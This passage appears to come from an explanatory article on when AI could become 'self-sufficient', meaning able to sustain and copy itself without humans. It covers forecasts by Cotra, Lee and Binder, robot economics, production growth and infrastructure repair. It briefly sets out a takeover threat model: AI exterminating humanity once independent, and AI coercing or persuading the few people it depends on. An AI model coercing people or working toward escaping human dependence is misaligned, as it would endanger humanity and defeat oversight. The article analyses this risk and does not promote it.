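Cotra calls an AI population self-sufficient if it could keep making copies of itself indefinitely after all humans died. The AIs would need to repair their own power stations and buildings, and eventually mine quartz and make chips from it. She chose this milestone partly because it bears on whether AI could exterminate humanity. An AI that killed everyone before it was self-sufficient would also shut itself down. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, makes the same point about today's systems, which are far from self-sufficient because they run on electricity from power plants that people operate.

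Nobody has counted how many people today's AI depends on, though Cotra guesses tens of millions. She wants someone to map the whole chain and track the number, because an AI that needed only a thousand people could perhaps coerce or persuade that many.

Progress can also be measured by how much a sector's output would fall if the people vanished. Cotra's newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, points out that the answer has always been 100 percent in every major sector, since tractors do not farm by themselves. A sector reaches "adequacy" when machines alone could produce anything at all, "parity" when losing the machines would reduce output more than losing the people, and "supremacy" when the people only get in the way. Cotra thinks AI research is close to adequacy, and expects chip and power production to follow once AI can learn physical skills from much less data.

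By this measure, communications networks are unusual. Data flows without anyone acting, and rings and routers would keep routing traffic around faults until the spare paths ran out. Output would fall slowly at first, much as STAR kept working until it had used up its spare parts.

Forecasts for full self-sufficiency differ widely. In January 2026 Cotra thought it might come within five years and would more likely than not come within ten. Lee gives it less than a 10 percent chance within 20 years, puts his median at 50 years and thinks there is a 10 or 20 percent chance it never happens.

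They disagree mainly about robots' bodies. Cotra suspects that humanoid robots are not yet useful mainly because their control software is poor, and AI research is improving that software quickly. Binder agrees. He thinks the hardware can do skilled work under competent control, because people have operated machines from a distance since the late 1940s to handle radioactive material and build structures under water. Lee thinks that hands, batteries and durability will take much longer. Six years before the conversation, he wrote that small delivery robots seemed about to be everywhere. The robots worked well and the company grew, but they still aren't everywhere, and he suspects that repairs and thin profits have held them back.

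Whether a robot pays for itself depends heavily on its durability. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot replacing a person paid $30 an hour would earn back its price in 1,000 hours, or six weeks of working day and night. Lee's example of a bad robot has to go back to the factory after a week with a worn-out elbow motor. It has then worked 168 hours and earned $5,040, so it pays for itself only if repairs are cheap and it goes back out about five more times.

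If robots do become good enough, Binder finds that production would double about once a year, based on the US government's tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others. An economy today cannot usefully build many more factories because it has no workers to staff them, and about four-fifths of what it produces goes to consumption. If factories could also make robot workers, nearly all output could go into more factories and robots. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project arrives at similar rates. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), even his plan for slowing AI down has the economy roughly doubling every year, with 8 percent of Americans in paid work by the mid-2030s.

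Binder also argues that if people must still do one task in 20, production can grow 20-fold before it runs short of workers, because everyone freed from the other 19 tasks can do the one that remains. This is sound when the remaining work is steady and easy to move, but repair work is neither. In the on-call example, 5 percent of the incidents made up 20 percent of the hours, so the same engineers could cover five times as many companies, not 20 times as many. Lee adds that the leftover work is scattered. Someone has to be at the mine in Chile when the machine there jams, and someone has to climb a pole to replace a fibre or crawl under a floor to connect one. He doubts that a few thousand people could ever be enough.

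Binder expects regulation to slow the robots without stopping them, because an automated factory can move to whichever country allows it. But the owners of a cable between Europe and Asia have to repair it where it broke, and in 2024 that meant negotiating with two rival governments in Yemen.

In Cotra's scenario, though, cable cuts would be one of the smaller problems. People cause most cable faults, so with no one fishing, anchoring or digging, the roughly 200 submarine repairs a year would fall to between 40 and 60. Power stations and chip factories would still wear out at their usual rate.
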